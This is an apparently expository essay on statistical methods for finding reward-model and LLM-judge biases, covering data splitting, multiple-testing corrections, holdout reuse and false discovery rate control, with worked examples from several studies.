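If the researcher adds noise to the verdicts, it does not matter how the model arrives at its proposals, but the test can be hard to calculate. The researcher could flip a random quarter of the verdicts, show the model only this altered version, and test the proposed features on the true verdicts, conditional on the altered ones. This is a form of data fission. Neufeld and colleagues note that statisticians have used fission for yes-or-no data, but that the resulting distribution often depends on the effect of interest in such a complicated way that inference becomes very difficult. With judge verdicts, the calculation is simple if the judge is equally likely to choose either response in every pair when the feature has no effect. In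 practice, one response is often clearly better for other reasons, and the calculation then requires the judge's probability of choosing each response in every pair.

The rerunning method is therefore the most realistic of these options for features that a language model proposes. It suits a search that runs automatically from a fixed prompt, is easy to repeat and tends to find the same few features. For an open-ended search, it is easier to keep some pairs hidden from the model and test the features on those.

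## Data splitting: an evolutionary search for reward model biases

If a researcher hides part of the data during a search, ordinary tests on the hidden part are valid however the search worked. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses this approach to study Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. A language model proposes possible biases of the reward model and revises the most promising ones over several rounds. The researchers then test the remaining biases on two sets of prompts that the search never used.

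### How the search works

Wang and colleagues call a feature a bias if the reward model scores responses higher when they have it, but an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers responses without it. The judge stands in for human readers. A preference for correct answers, for example, does not count as a bias, because the judge would prefer them too.

To measure a feature's effect, another language model (the rewriter) adds the feature to existing responses and changes as little else as possible. The reward difference is how much higher, on average, the reward model scores the new version than the original. The judge's win rate is the share of pairs in which it prefers the new version, counting ties as half a win.

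Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and questions about the assistant's political opinions. One language model generated scenarios for each topic, and another generated several prompts per scenario. The search runs separately on each topic.

1. Six open-weight models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. After merging similar proposals, the program keeps 64.
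3. GPT-5 mini adds each feature to responses from a batch of 16 or 32 prompts. The program measures the reward difference and the judge's win rate.
4. The program keeps the 16 features that best combine a high reward difference with a low win rate.
5. A language model sees these results and writes four variations of each survivor. The survivors and their variations go back to step 3.

After five rounds, the search has tried up to 320 features per topic and kept ten. A Bonferroni correction for 320 tests would not be valid on the same data, because the list of features was not fixed in advance.

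The most surprising discovery was that the reward model favours triple spaces between words. It came from the topic of political opinions, where one sampled answer happened to contain a typo.

| Round | Feature | Reward difference | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
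| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model gave lower scores to answers with the first two features, but the search kept them because it also selects for features that the judge rates poorly. Few researchers would have listed triple spaces in advance. Wang and colleagues also planted artificial biases in a reward model and found that step 2 works best when some sampled answers have the feature and others do not. Later rounds can find features that no sampled answer had. With the same total of 320 features, five rounds seemed to find stronger biases than one large round, but Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

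### Validation and test

Wang and colleagues then validated the ten features from each topic on new prompts, using three rewriters (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) instead of one. They pooled the three sets of results and multiplied each p-value by the number of features in validation. A feature passed if both the reward model's preference for it and the judge's dislike of it were significant at the 5% level. They then removed duplicates and features that people would not object to, which left 17 features from 7 of the 20 topics.

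The final test used a third set of prompts and a stricter rule, which required the effect to be present with at least two of the three rewriters. Each rewriter gave a separate p-value, and Wang and colleagues doubled the second-smallest. If the effect exists with one rewriter at most, the other two p-values are due to chance alone, and the second-smallest of the three is at least as large as the smaller of those two. Doubling corrects for the two chances of getting a low p-value. They then multiplied the result by 17 and required it to be below 0.01 for both the reward model and the judge.

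Ten of the 17 features passed. Triple spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced version in only 2% of pairs. The reward model also favoured responses that claim to learn continuously from interactions. When users asked the assistant to affirm a conspiracy theory, the reward model favoured responses that suggest seeing a mental health professional if the topic causes distress.

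Two of the ten are weaker than they look, because the rule did not require the same two rewriters to meet both conditions. They are encouraging a conspiracy theorist to document observations and describing the mistakes that get people caught. With Claude's rewrites, the reward model favored these features, but the judge slightly preferred them too (55% and 57%). With Grok's, the judge preferred responses without them, but the reward model showed no preference. Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites met both conditions.

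Wang and colleagues do not report effect sizes from validation, so readers cannot measure the winner's curse by comparing them with the test results. They give an earlier figure only for triple spaces, whose reward difference rose from 0.41 in the search to between 1.0 and 1.3 in the test. Judging by the test results, an average over 32 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.4, so this rise could be due to chance.

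The test results do suggest that the search selected features suited to its rewriter. The search used only GPT-5 mini to rewrite responses, and in the test GPT-5 mini gave the largest reward difference for 12 of the 17 features. Its average difference was 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 for Claude and 0.8 for Grok. GPT-5 mini may make stronger edits, but the search may also have favoured features that GPT-5 mini expresses in a way the reward model scores highly. Testing on new prompts would leave that advantage in place, so a test also needs new rewriters.

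### Seven failures that are not seven false positives

The table shows the seven features that failed the final test. Each cell lists the figures for GPT-5 mini, Claude and Grok, in that order.

| Feature | Reward difference | Judge's win rate | Not significant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notes:" section in code documentation | 0.77, 0.56, 0.26 | 43%, 50%, 35% | Both |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | Judge |
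| Claims to have run a search | 2.68, 0.19, 0.67 | 56%, 46%, 34% | Both |
| Vocabulary of cognitive psychology | 2.22, 0.42, 0.24 | 21%, 29%, 23% | Reward model |
| "What would change my view" sentence | 3.08, 1.99, 1.71 | 43%, 59%, 33% | Judge |
| Silent or natural-sound version of each video idea | 3.06, 2.01, 0.01 | 42%, 51%, 44% | Judge |
| Long bullets instead of short, punchy lines | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | Reward model |

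Averaged over the three rewriters, the reward model preferred all seven features, and the judge disliked all but "Hope this helps!". That feature is the most likely false positive, but only the judge's dislike of it failed to replicate, and the reward model's preference for it is not in doubt.

The other failures were due in large part to how strict the test was. To pass, a feature needed a p-value below 0.01 / (2 × 17), or about 0.0003, with at least two rewriters, which takes an effect of 3.4 standard errors. With about 250 pairs per rewriter, the judge's win rate had to be around 40% or lower. If the true win rate were 40% with every rewriter, a feature would meet this condition only about 40% of the time, and at 45%, almost never. With the usual threshold of 0.05 and no correction for the 17 features, 14 would have passed.

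Imperfect rewriting also weakened some effects. For the long bullets, 30% of the original responses already had the feature, and only 77% of the rewritten ones did.

Seven false positives would also be surprising given the earlier validation. Its Bonferroni correction limited the chance of a false finding in each topic to 5% for the reward model and 5% for the judge, so on average at most two of the 20 topics would have a false finding. This limit may be too low, because the reward differences for the three rewrites of one response had a correlation of about 0.5. If the pooled test counted the rewrites as separate observations, its standard errors were about 1.4 times too small.

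### Why any search is allowed

Suppose again that a judge decides every pair by tossing a coin. A search through half of the pairs will find features that seem to matter, but those features have no advantage in the other half, because the coin tosses there are unrelated to the search. Rasines and Young (2021) put this formally in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*. The two parts are independent, so the distribution of the second part is the same whatever the search selected in the first.

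Data splitting gives an interval conditional coverage without requiring the researcher to describe how the search chose a feature. The researcher can use a language model, look at plots or reword a feature twenty times, as long as they use only the first part of the data. The estimates from the second part are also free of the winner's curse if the researcher reports every feature tested there. Reporting only the largest estimate reintroduces the curse, though to a smaller degree.

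*High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) explains that tests on the second part of the data still need a correction for multiple testing, but only for the features that reach that part. Wang and colleagues therefore corrected by a factor of 17, although their searches tried thousands of features.

Before looking at the second part of the data, the researcher must settle everything that affects the result, including the wording of each feature and the instructions to the rewriter. The test is also no longer valid if the researcher revises a feature after seeing the result and tests it again on the same data.

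### The price and the choice of fraction

A confidence interval from half of the data is √2, or about 1.4, times as wide as one from all of it. For a single feature, it extends 2.8 full-data standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. A Bonferroni interval for nine features on all the data is equally wide, so a researcher with a fixed list of five would get narrower intervals by using all the data with a Bonferroni correction. If ten features are tested on the second half, splitting gives narrower intervals only when the original list had more than about 700. Splitting also makes the search more likely to miss a real bias, because the search uses only half the data.

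An even split is rarely best. In *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, Yin and Small (2026) simulated studies with up to 1,000 outcomes, with the treatment affecting a tenth of them. They used one part of the data to pick promising outcomes and the rest to test them. They recommend using about 60% of the data for testing to control the familywise error rate, and about 90% to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

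The exact share of the data kept for testing matters little. With 1,000 outcomes and 200 matched pairs of people, any share from 58% to 76% gave at least 95% of the best power under familywise control. In that setting, with no hidden confounding, splitting found 31% of the real effects, compared with 35% for Bonferroni on all the data. However, the outcomes came from a fixed list, and splitting is most useful when there is no such list.

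Reserving 90% of the data for testing is suitable only for a large dataset. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) gives the example of 234 pairs and 46 hypotheses. A tenth of that data is 23 pairs, which may be too few to choose hypotheses sensibly. The search depends more on the number of pairs than on their share of the data, so its share can shrink as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues' search measured features on at most 144 prompts per topic. For rare events, such as a monitor's flags, the number of events limits both the search and the test more than the number of transcripts does.

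Wang and colleagues could also have a language model write more prompts whenever they needed them. Their main expense was the judge's verdicts. Researchers who search for biases in a finished set of human preferences can't add pairs this way, so every pair they use for testing is one fewer for the search.

Rasines and Young propose a way to use every observation for both searching and testing. The researcher draws random noise W for each outcome Y, searches on Y + W and tests on Y − W. If Y and W are normally distributed with the same variance, Y + W and Y − W are independent. Averaged over the possible splits, the resulting intervals are shorter than those from splitting the data in half.

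The method is a poor fit for a reward model because the model always gives the same text the same score. The randomness comes instead from which prompts and responses the researcher sampled, and both versions of the data contain the same ones. The held-out data therefore has to consist of different prompts.

### Results that depend on the split

Two researchers who split the same data at random may reach different conclusions. *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008) calls this a "p-value lottery". Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, measured its effect in published economic research. In a study of 890 trainees in India, the split alone could determine whether the estimated effect of a job information programme was statistically significant. In data on 390 political candidates in Sierra Leone, the split changed how many of 48 characteristics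 a standard procedure selected as relevant, and the most common results were 14 and none.

A remedy is to repeat the search and the test on many splits and combine the p-values for each feature. According to *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012), twice the average is a valid p-value however closely the splits are related, so the average must be at most 0.025 for significance at the 5% level. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that the factor of two cannot be smaller if the rule ignores the order of the splits, although other rules can do better. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) offers a less conservative alternative, which uses subsamples of the data to work out how small the average must be.

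Ritzwoller and Romano's rule determines how many splits to average. The researcher chooses a tolerance ξ and a probability β, and keeps drawing splits until the estimated variance of the average is at most

½ (ξ / z)²,

where z is Φ⁻¹(1 − β/2), or 1.96 if β is 5%. Two researchers who follow this rule on the same data will get results that differ by more than ξ with a probability of about β. Suppose that a win-rate difference has a standard deviation of 2 points between splits. To keep the chance of a disagreement larger than half a point down to 5%, a researcher needs about 120 splits.

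Averaging works only if the same features are found in different splits. *Resampling-Based Multisplit Inference for High-Dimensional Regression* (2022) describes a method that gives a variable a p-value of 1 in every split that does not select it. Since a language model rarely words a feature the same way twice, its features would get a p-value of 1 in most splits unless the researcher had a rule for matching descriptions. The researcher would also have to run 120 searches.

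For a search like this, it is more practical to split the data once and publish the random seed before the search begins, so that nobody can try several splits and keep the best. The findings still depend on which split was drawn, but the test's error rate is correct.

### Related prompts and annotators

Splitting works only if the two parts are independent, and dividing the pairs at random does not guarantee this. Wang and colleagues generated several prompts from each scenario but do not specify whether they kept prompts from the same scenario in the same part. Suppose ten prompts concern the same political scandal, and the reward model happens to give answers about that scandal higher scores when they contain a certain phrase. If five of the prompts are in each part, this quirk will inflate the phrase's measured effect in both the search and the test.

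When the verdicts come from humans, all of an annotator's verdicts also have to go in the same split. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. They compared how well the models predicted pairs that were in the training data with how well they predicted pairs that were not. They split the data by user so that a model could not learn a user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to others.

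In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar topics, but almost all of them came from a second wave of recruitment. In PRISM, the best predictor of the models' performance was which of 21 chatbots had written the responses. A mined feature could likewise reflect a recruitment wave or one chatbot's style. Such a feature would replicate in a second half of the data with the same users and chatbots, but it might not replicate anywhere else.

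Verhoeven and colleagues used a part of Community Alignment with 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, or about 178 per user. Randomly splitting the pairs would put nearly every user in both halves.

Splitting by user makes the halves independent, but pairs from the same user within the test half are still correlated. If each user contributes m pairs and any two of that user's results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for uncorrelated pairs. With m = 178 and a correlation of only 0.02, that factor is 4.5, and the true standard error is 2.1 times the usual one. This widens the interval more than giving up half of the data does. A bootstrap that resamples whole users accounts for the correlation.

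### A real effect with the wrong name

A successful replication shows that some difference between the responses influences the evaluator, but the description of that difference may still be wrong. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) therefore requires human labels as well as data splitting. Its method compares two groups of texts, such as answers from the treatment and control groups of an experiment, in four steps.

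1. A language model reads some of the texts, sees which group each came from and proposes themes that separate the groups.
2. The researchers publicly archive these themes before anyone opens the remaining data.
3. A person scores the remaining texts on each theme without knowing their groups.
4. The researchers compare the scores of the two groups.

Splitting the data protects against themes that fit the first texts by chance, and the human scores protect against a model that labels texts by something other than what the theme describes. For bias mining, the two groups would be winning and losing responses, and the person scoring them would not know which had won. Modarressi and colleagues also measure how complete the themes are by comparing how well the themes predict a text's group with how well an unrestricted model predicts it.

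Wang and colleagues used language models for most of this work, and people checked only the shortlist. One check supports the descriptions. A language model compared responses before and after rewriting and guessed which feature the rewriter had added. Another model rated the guess as the same or essentially the same as the true description in 93% of cases. This shows that the descriptions fit the edits, but the reward model may still be responding to some other aspect of those edits.

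Their own example concerns questions about plausible but made-up events. The search found that the reward model favours answers that include a short, unsourced quotation from a named official as evidence. In the test, the quotation raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points, while the judge preferred the version with it in 8% to 18% of pairs. Before seeing these results, Wang and colleagues had written a broader feature by hand, the inclusion of specific invented details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points, and the win rate with the judge was 16%. The quotation therefore seems to be a special case of a preference for invented detail. A developer who trained the reward model only against unsourced quotations might leave most of the problem in place.

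Even the broader description may not be right, because the reward model might favour almost any extra content after a bare refusal. In the three quotation examples that Wang and colleagues print, the original response is a brief statement that the model cannot confirm or provide the information. The rewriter was supposed to keep the length about the same, but a quotation makes such a short response noticeably longer. Adding an accurate sentence as long as the quotation to the same original responses would help to separate the two explanations.

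A description of a bias can also be too broad. Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics and found that the average effect was positive in 13 and negative in seven, ranging from +2.4 points for conspiracy theories to −3.7 for workplace emails. "Prefers triple spaces" is therefore accurate only for some kinds of prompt, including the political questions where the search found this bias.

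## A test set used again and again: BiasScope

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a system that searches for biases in LLM judges, also tests its candidate biases on held-out data. But it uses the results to guide the next round of search and then tests on the same data again, which data splitting does not allow. It ran up to four rounds of search per judge and tested the candidates from every round on the same 620 pairs of answers.

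### How the search works

BiasScope searches for biases on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. It tests them on JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs each contain one correct and one subtly wrong answer to a question about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code. The judge makes an error when it picks the worse response. A second language model, the teacher, rewrites responses and names biases. The search starts from a list of seven known biases, such as favouring long responses or appeals to authority.

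1. The teacher rewrites the worse response in each RewardBench pair to display a bias drawn at random from the list. Its instructions are to leave the final answer unchanged.
2. The judge compares the responses and gives its reasons. Where it chose wrongly, the program asks it to explain the choice in more detail.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, decides whether a bias caused each mistake, and names and defines any bias it finds. It then merges similar ones.
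4. For each new bias, the teacher rewrites all 620 wrong answers in JudgeBench to display it. The program keeps the bias if the judge's error rate is higher than on the unedited pairs.
5. The kept biases join the list, and the next round begins.

| Judge | Biases kept | Error rate, unedited | Average error rate, edited | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | 4.5 |
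| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | 5.8 |

The average rise over the seven judges is 6.9 points.

### Keeping every bias with a positive result

The rule in step 4 has no significance test, so a bias passes if the judge makes even one more error in 620 pairs. An inert edit, one that changes the wording but makes the judge no more likely to err, will still flip some verdicts, because rewording can change the outcome when the judge's choice was close. These flips are as likely to correct an error as to cause one, so an inert edit passes slightly less than half the time, because a tie fails.

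If a share f of the n verdicts flips, the change in the error rate has a standard error of √(f/n). For inert edits that pass, the changes form the positive half of a roughly normal distribution, so they average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. Lai and colleagues do not report f, so the table uses several values of f for 620 pairs.

| Share of verdicts that flip | Standard error | Average rise among inert edits that pass |
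|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 25% | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 2.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 100% | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |

If a quarter of the verdicts flipped, a list containing only inert edits would thus show an average rise of about 1.6 points. The rule inflates real biases less, since most of them would have passed it anyway. At the same flip rate, it adds an average of 0.6 points to a true rise of 2 points, and 0.1 to a true rise of 4.

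Selection by sign therefore cannot account for an average rise of 6.9 points, because it would produce less than half of that even if every verdict flipped.

### Single entries and counts

The evidence for individual biases is weaker. For Qwen3-8B, Lai and colleagues report the result for each bias the program kept. "Moral licensing" raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, which is two or three extra errors, and "stereotype bias" raised it to 37.5%. The program remeasured the error rate on the unedited pairs in each round, and it ranged from 36.6% to 37.1%. "Moral licensing" would have been rejected if the program had compared it with the third round's baseline.

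The other twelve rises range from 3.8 to 10.1 points. With a standard error of 2 points, each would be significant in a one-sided test if it were the only rise tested.

The number of biases a judge has is also uncertain. Inert edits fail about as often as they pass, so the number of failed candidates would give a rough estimate of how many inert ones passed. The paper does not report how many candidates failed.

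BiasScope also compares every candidate with the same baseline. If the original wording happens to suit the judge, nearly every edit will seem to do harm. Suppose the original and ten inert rewrites are equally likely to have the lowest error rate. The probability that all ten rewrites pass is then 1 in 11, compared with about 1 in 1,000 if the baselines were independent.

Lai and colleagues found fewer biases in larger Qwen2.5 models (48, 27 and 19) and concluded that stronger judges are less affected by bias. However, when a judge makes fewer mistakes on RewardBench, the teacher also has fewer explanations from which to propose candidate biases. The count also depends on how similar biases are merged. For example, Qwen3-8B's list has both "educational value bias" and "educational bias".

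### What the average rise measures

The rise in errors is real, but the named biases may not be its cause. Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the teacher sometimes turned a wrong answer into a correct one, so choosing it was not a mistake. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared the final answers in each pair and found that they matched in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of a sample of rewritten ones. Altered answers could therefore explain at most about 2 of the 6.9 points. That is a small part of the average rise, but more than the whole rise for "moral licensing" or "stereotype bias".

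The other explanation is length. On RewardBench, where the rewritten responses were about 30% longer than the originals, the edits raised the error rates of LLaMA and Mistral by about 21 points on average. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten responses to roughly their original length, the increase shrank to 2.2 points. They conclude that length is not the main cause, because responses rewritten only to be longer did 2.5 points worse than the originals after being shortened in the same way.

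This comparison suggests that some of the effect comes from content. But cutting off the end of a response also damages it, so the test cannot show how much of the 21 points was due to length.

A more informative control would compare each biased rewrite with a neutral rewrite by the same teacher, which would remove the effect of rewriting itself. The teacher is a much larger model than the judges, and any response it rewrites may become more fluent or persuasive. If rewriting alone raised the error rate by 5 points, a bias with a meaningless name would pass the rule more than 99% of the time. The choice of teacher also matters, since Qwen2.5-7B's average error rate rose from 48.1% to 56.5% when GPT-OSS-120B replaced the usual teacher, although the two teachers also proposed different biases.

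Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o's error rate was 74.7%, compared with 36.7% on JudgeBench. From 6,200 rewritten pairs, they kept only those that another judge, Qwen3-32B, got wrong in both orders, and then removed unsuitable ones by hand. Pairs that one judge gets wrong tend to be hard for others, even without any edit, so the increase reflects both the biases and the selection of difficult pairs.

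### What reusing the test set adds

Reusing a test set can make pure noise look like a real effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their simulated analyst tried to predict random labels from 10,000 random variables. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and held-out data, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the same held-out data. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%.

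BiasScope's search gets much less information from its test set. JudgeBench affects later rounds only through the decisions to keep or reject each bias, and the teacher never sees which pairs the judge got wrong. Lai and colleagues also tried testing all the candidates at the end instead of after each round. This left LLaMA with 27 biases instead of 29 and Qwen2.5-7B with 21 instead of 27, but the average error rates changed by at most 0.3 points. Reuse therefore seems to have added little to the average. Similarly, in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) cite an analysis of over 100 machine learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. They warn, however, that the risk grows when developers see scores on several criteria instead of one.

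A guarantee for each entry requires a correction, and Dwork and colleagues show how to make one when the feedback consists of yes-or-no answers. Ten such answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and each combination determines which candidates the search produces. An ordinary test is valid for each of these candidates, so the researcher only has to correct for all the candidates that could have arisen.

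The table applies this to 620 pairs, with ten candidates per round and 25% of verdicts flipping. Each of the four rounds gets an equal share of the 5% chance of any false finding.

| Round | Candidates that could have arisen | Smallest significant rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.1 points |
| 2 | 10,240 | 9.5 points |
| 3 | about 10 million | 12.0 points |
| 4 | about 11 billion | 14.1 points |

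On these assumptions, six of Qwen3-8B's 14 biases would pass, five of them from the first round. If the program tested all 40 candidates once at the end, the threshold would be 6.1 points for each. Since testing at the end barely changed the average error rates, it is the better choice for a set of this size.

By the same reasoning, in a single test at the 5% level with 620 pairs, a rise of 6.9 points would remain significant after about seven earlier yes-or-no answers, and a rise of 10 points after about 17. With ten times as many pairs, the 6.9-point rise would remain significant after about 85.

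Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use this kind of count in REUSE, a method for AI systems that improve themselves. Their program accepts at most one candidate per round, so ten candidates have 11 possible outcomes instead of 1,024. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is about

√(2fL/n),

where L is the logarithm of 2 divided by the error rate allotted to that test. For 620 pairs with the same flip rate, this is 7.7 points in the first round and 12.3 in the fourth if the program accepted a candidate in every earlier round.

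Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a model that repeatedly revised a program for classifying land by its forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds and a test set of 2,000 examples. One comparison method, much like BiasScope's rule, accepted the best candidate in each round if its score rose at all. Over 30 runs, 75 of the roughly 390 changes this method accepted brought no improvement on separate data. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, all real improvements, and its final programs were about as good. A Bonferroni correction that ignored the feedback also made no false acceptances, so the experiment does not show that counting histories was necessary. REUSE found more improvements than Bonferroni because it allots more of its error rate to early rounds.

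### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a method, Thresholdout, that can return numbers as well as yes-or-no answers. The researcher can explore a training set freely, but only the program running Thresholdout can read the held-out set. When testing a judge, the researcher might ask how often it errs when the wrong answers sound formal.

1. The program computes the error rate on both sets.
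2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, it returns the rate from the training set. The researcher learns only that the sets roughly agree.
3. Otherwise, it returns the held-out rate with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single pair, so the answers reveal little about the quirks of the held-out set. A question uses up the budget only if the sets disagree on it. We can therefore use a large held-out set to answer a huge number of questions, as long as the sets disagree on few of them.

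JudgeBench's 620 pairs are far too few for the proof to guarantee even one answer. The theorem's constants require about 2.7 million pairs to guarantee one answer to within 5 points with 95% confidence, whereas an ordinary estimate for a question fixed in advance needs about 400. Dwork and colleagues say that their constants are not meant for direct use, and in their simulation a held-out set of 10,000 with much less noise was enough to prevent overfitting. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that worst-case guarantees of this kind are often no better than simple data splitting.

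### Inference after a stable selection

The noisy selection method of Zrnic and Jordan also applies to yes-or-no decisions like BiasScope's. They call a selection stable if someone who knows how the data are generated, but hasn't seen them, could predict the probability of each choice to within a factor of e^η. A small η means the choice depends little on random variation in the data. The researcher can then compute an ordinary confidence interval on the same data, but with an error rate of δe^(−η) instead of δ.

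In BiasScope, the program would add random noise to each measured rise and keep the bias if the sum was above zero. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The average size of the noise is zσ/η, where σ is the standard error and z is 2.58 if the researcher reserves one percentage point of the total error rate for unusually unlucky datasets.

Without noise, a single yes-or-no decision has two outcomes, so halving the error rate is enough to correct for it. Noise is worthwhile only if it makes the correction smaller, which requires e^η to be less than 2. For 620 pairs and a flip rate of 25%, the noise would then have to average more than 7.5 points, larger than the typical rise BiasScope reports. A real bias of that size would often fail by chance. Reducing the noise to one point with the same correction would take about 35,000 pairs.

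## False discovery rate with replication: UNMASK on reward model data

BiasScope used its test set to guide the search. A safer design uses the held-out data only after the list of features is complete. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) do this in *UNMASK* with a system that looks for surface features that predict a text's label. They built it for text classifiers, then ran its first stages on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Their correction limits the expected share of findings that are false (the false discovery rate, or FDR) rather than the chance of any false finding.

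### Features written as code

1. GPT-4o reads batches of texts without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any text, such as "has more than 300 words".
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules. The program then merges near-duplicates.
3. The program runs every rule on every text and divides the texts into a discovery part (70%) and a validation part (30%) with the same mix of labels.
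4. On the discovery part, it tests each rule against each label with Fisher's exact test. A rule passes if it is significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, has an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and is true of at least five texts.
5. It repeats the test on the validation part and keeps the rules that are still significant with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
6. It scores the survivors by odds ratio, frequency and precision (the share of texts with the feature that have the label), and removes rules that overlap.

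The odds of being chosen are the number of chosen responses divided by the number of rejected ones. The odds ratio divides the odds for responses with the feature by the odds for the rest, so 1 means no association. Fisher's exact test calculates how often randomly shuffling the labels would produce an association at least as strong. It needs no normal approximation, so it suits rare features.

Because the rules are code, nobody can change which responses have a feature by adjusting a prompt. Steps 1 and 2 also don't use the labels, so a correction for the number of rules would be valid even without the split, though the split adds a replication.

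### Benjamini-Hochberg on fifteen p-values

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, illustrate their procedure with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/15, the second with 0.05 × 2/15 and so on. The last result whose p-value falls below its threshold counts as a finding, as do all the results before it. The table shows the six smallest p-values.

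| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | 0.0033 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | 0.0033 |

The other nine p-values are also above their thresholds, so the procedure gives four findings and Bonferroni gives three. The fourth is the difference in deaths. A p-value above its own threshold still counts as a finding if a larger p-value is below its threshold. If the fifth p-value had been 0.016, the fourth would have counted even at 0.014.

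The procedure picks the largest p-value cut-off that keeps the expected number of false findings at or below 5% of all findings. With 15 tests, accepting every p-value up to 0.0095 gives four findings, of which at most 15 × 0.0095, or 0.14, would be false on average. That is 3.6% of the four. Raising the cut-off to 0.0201 would add a fifth finding, but the expected number of false ones would rise to 0.30, or 6% of the five.

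If no feature has any effect, every finding is false, and FDR control limits the chance of any finding to 5%, just as familywise control does. The two differ when many effects are real. Among 100 findings, a 5% FDR permits five false ones on average, while Bonferroni makes even one unlikely. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their criterion for screening, where a second phase will check the leads, as is often the case in bias mining. Familywise control is the better choice if a developer will retrain a reward model against the top findings.

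The 5% guarantee applies to the whole list, averaged over repetitions of the study, so it does not cover a selection of the ten most striking entries. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof also assumes independent tests, but many of UNMASK's rules overlap ("more than 300 words", "more than 350 words"). A version based on e-values, an alternative to p-values discussed with DISCO below, does not need that assumption.

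Replication removes most of the false positives from the list. Suppose 100 features pass the discovery stage and five of them have no effect. Each of the five has at most about a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction, so on average about 0.1 of them pass the second test. Real effects must also pass both tests, and the second is harder because standard errors are 1.5 times as large in the validation part as in the discovery part.

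### What the rules found in RewardBench 2

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Except for the 102 prompts in the Ties subset, each has one response to choose and three to reject. A feature with no effect would therefore appear in a rejected response 75% of the time, so a precision of 82% is less impressive than it sounds. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK separately on each subset.

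| Subset | Significant features | Example | Associated label | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase, prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown headers | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% |
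| Precise instruction following | 0 (of 95 candidates) | – | – | – | – |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 | 84% |

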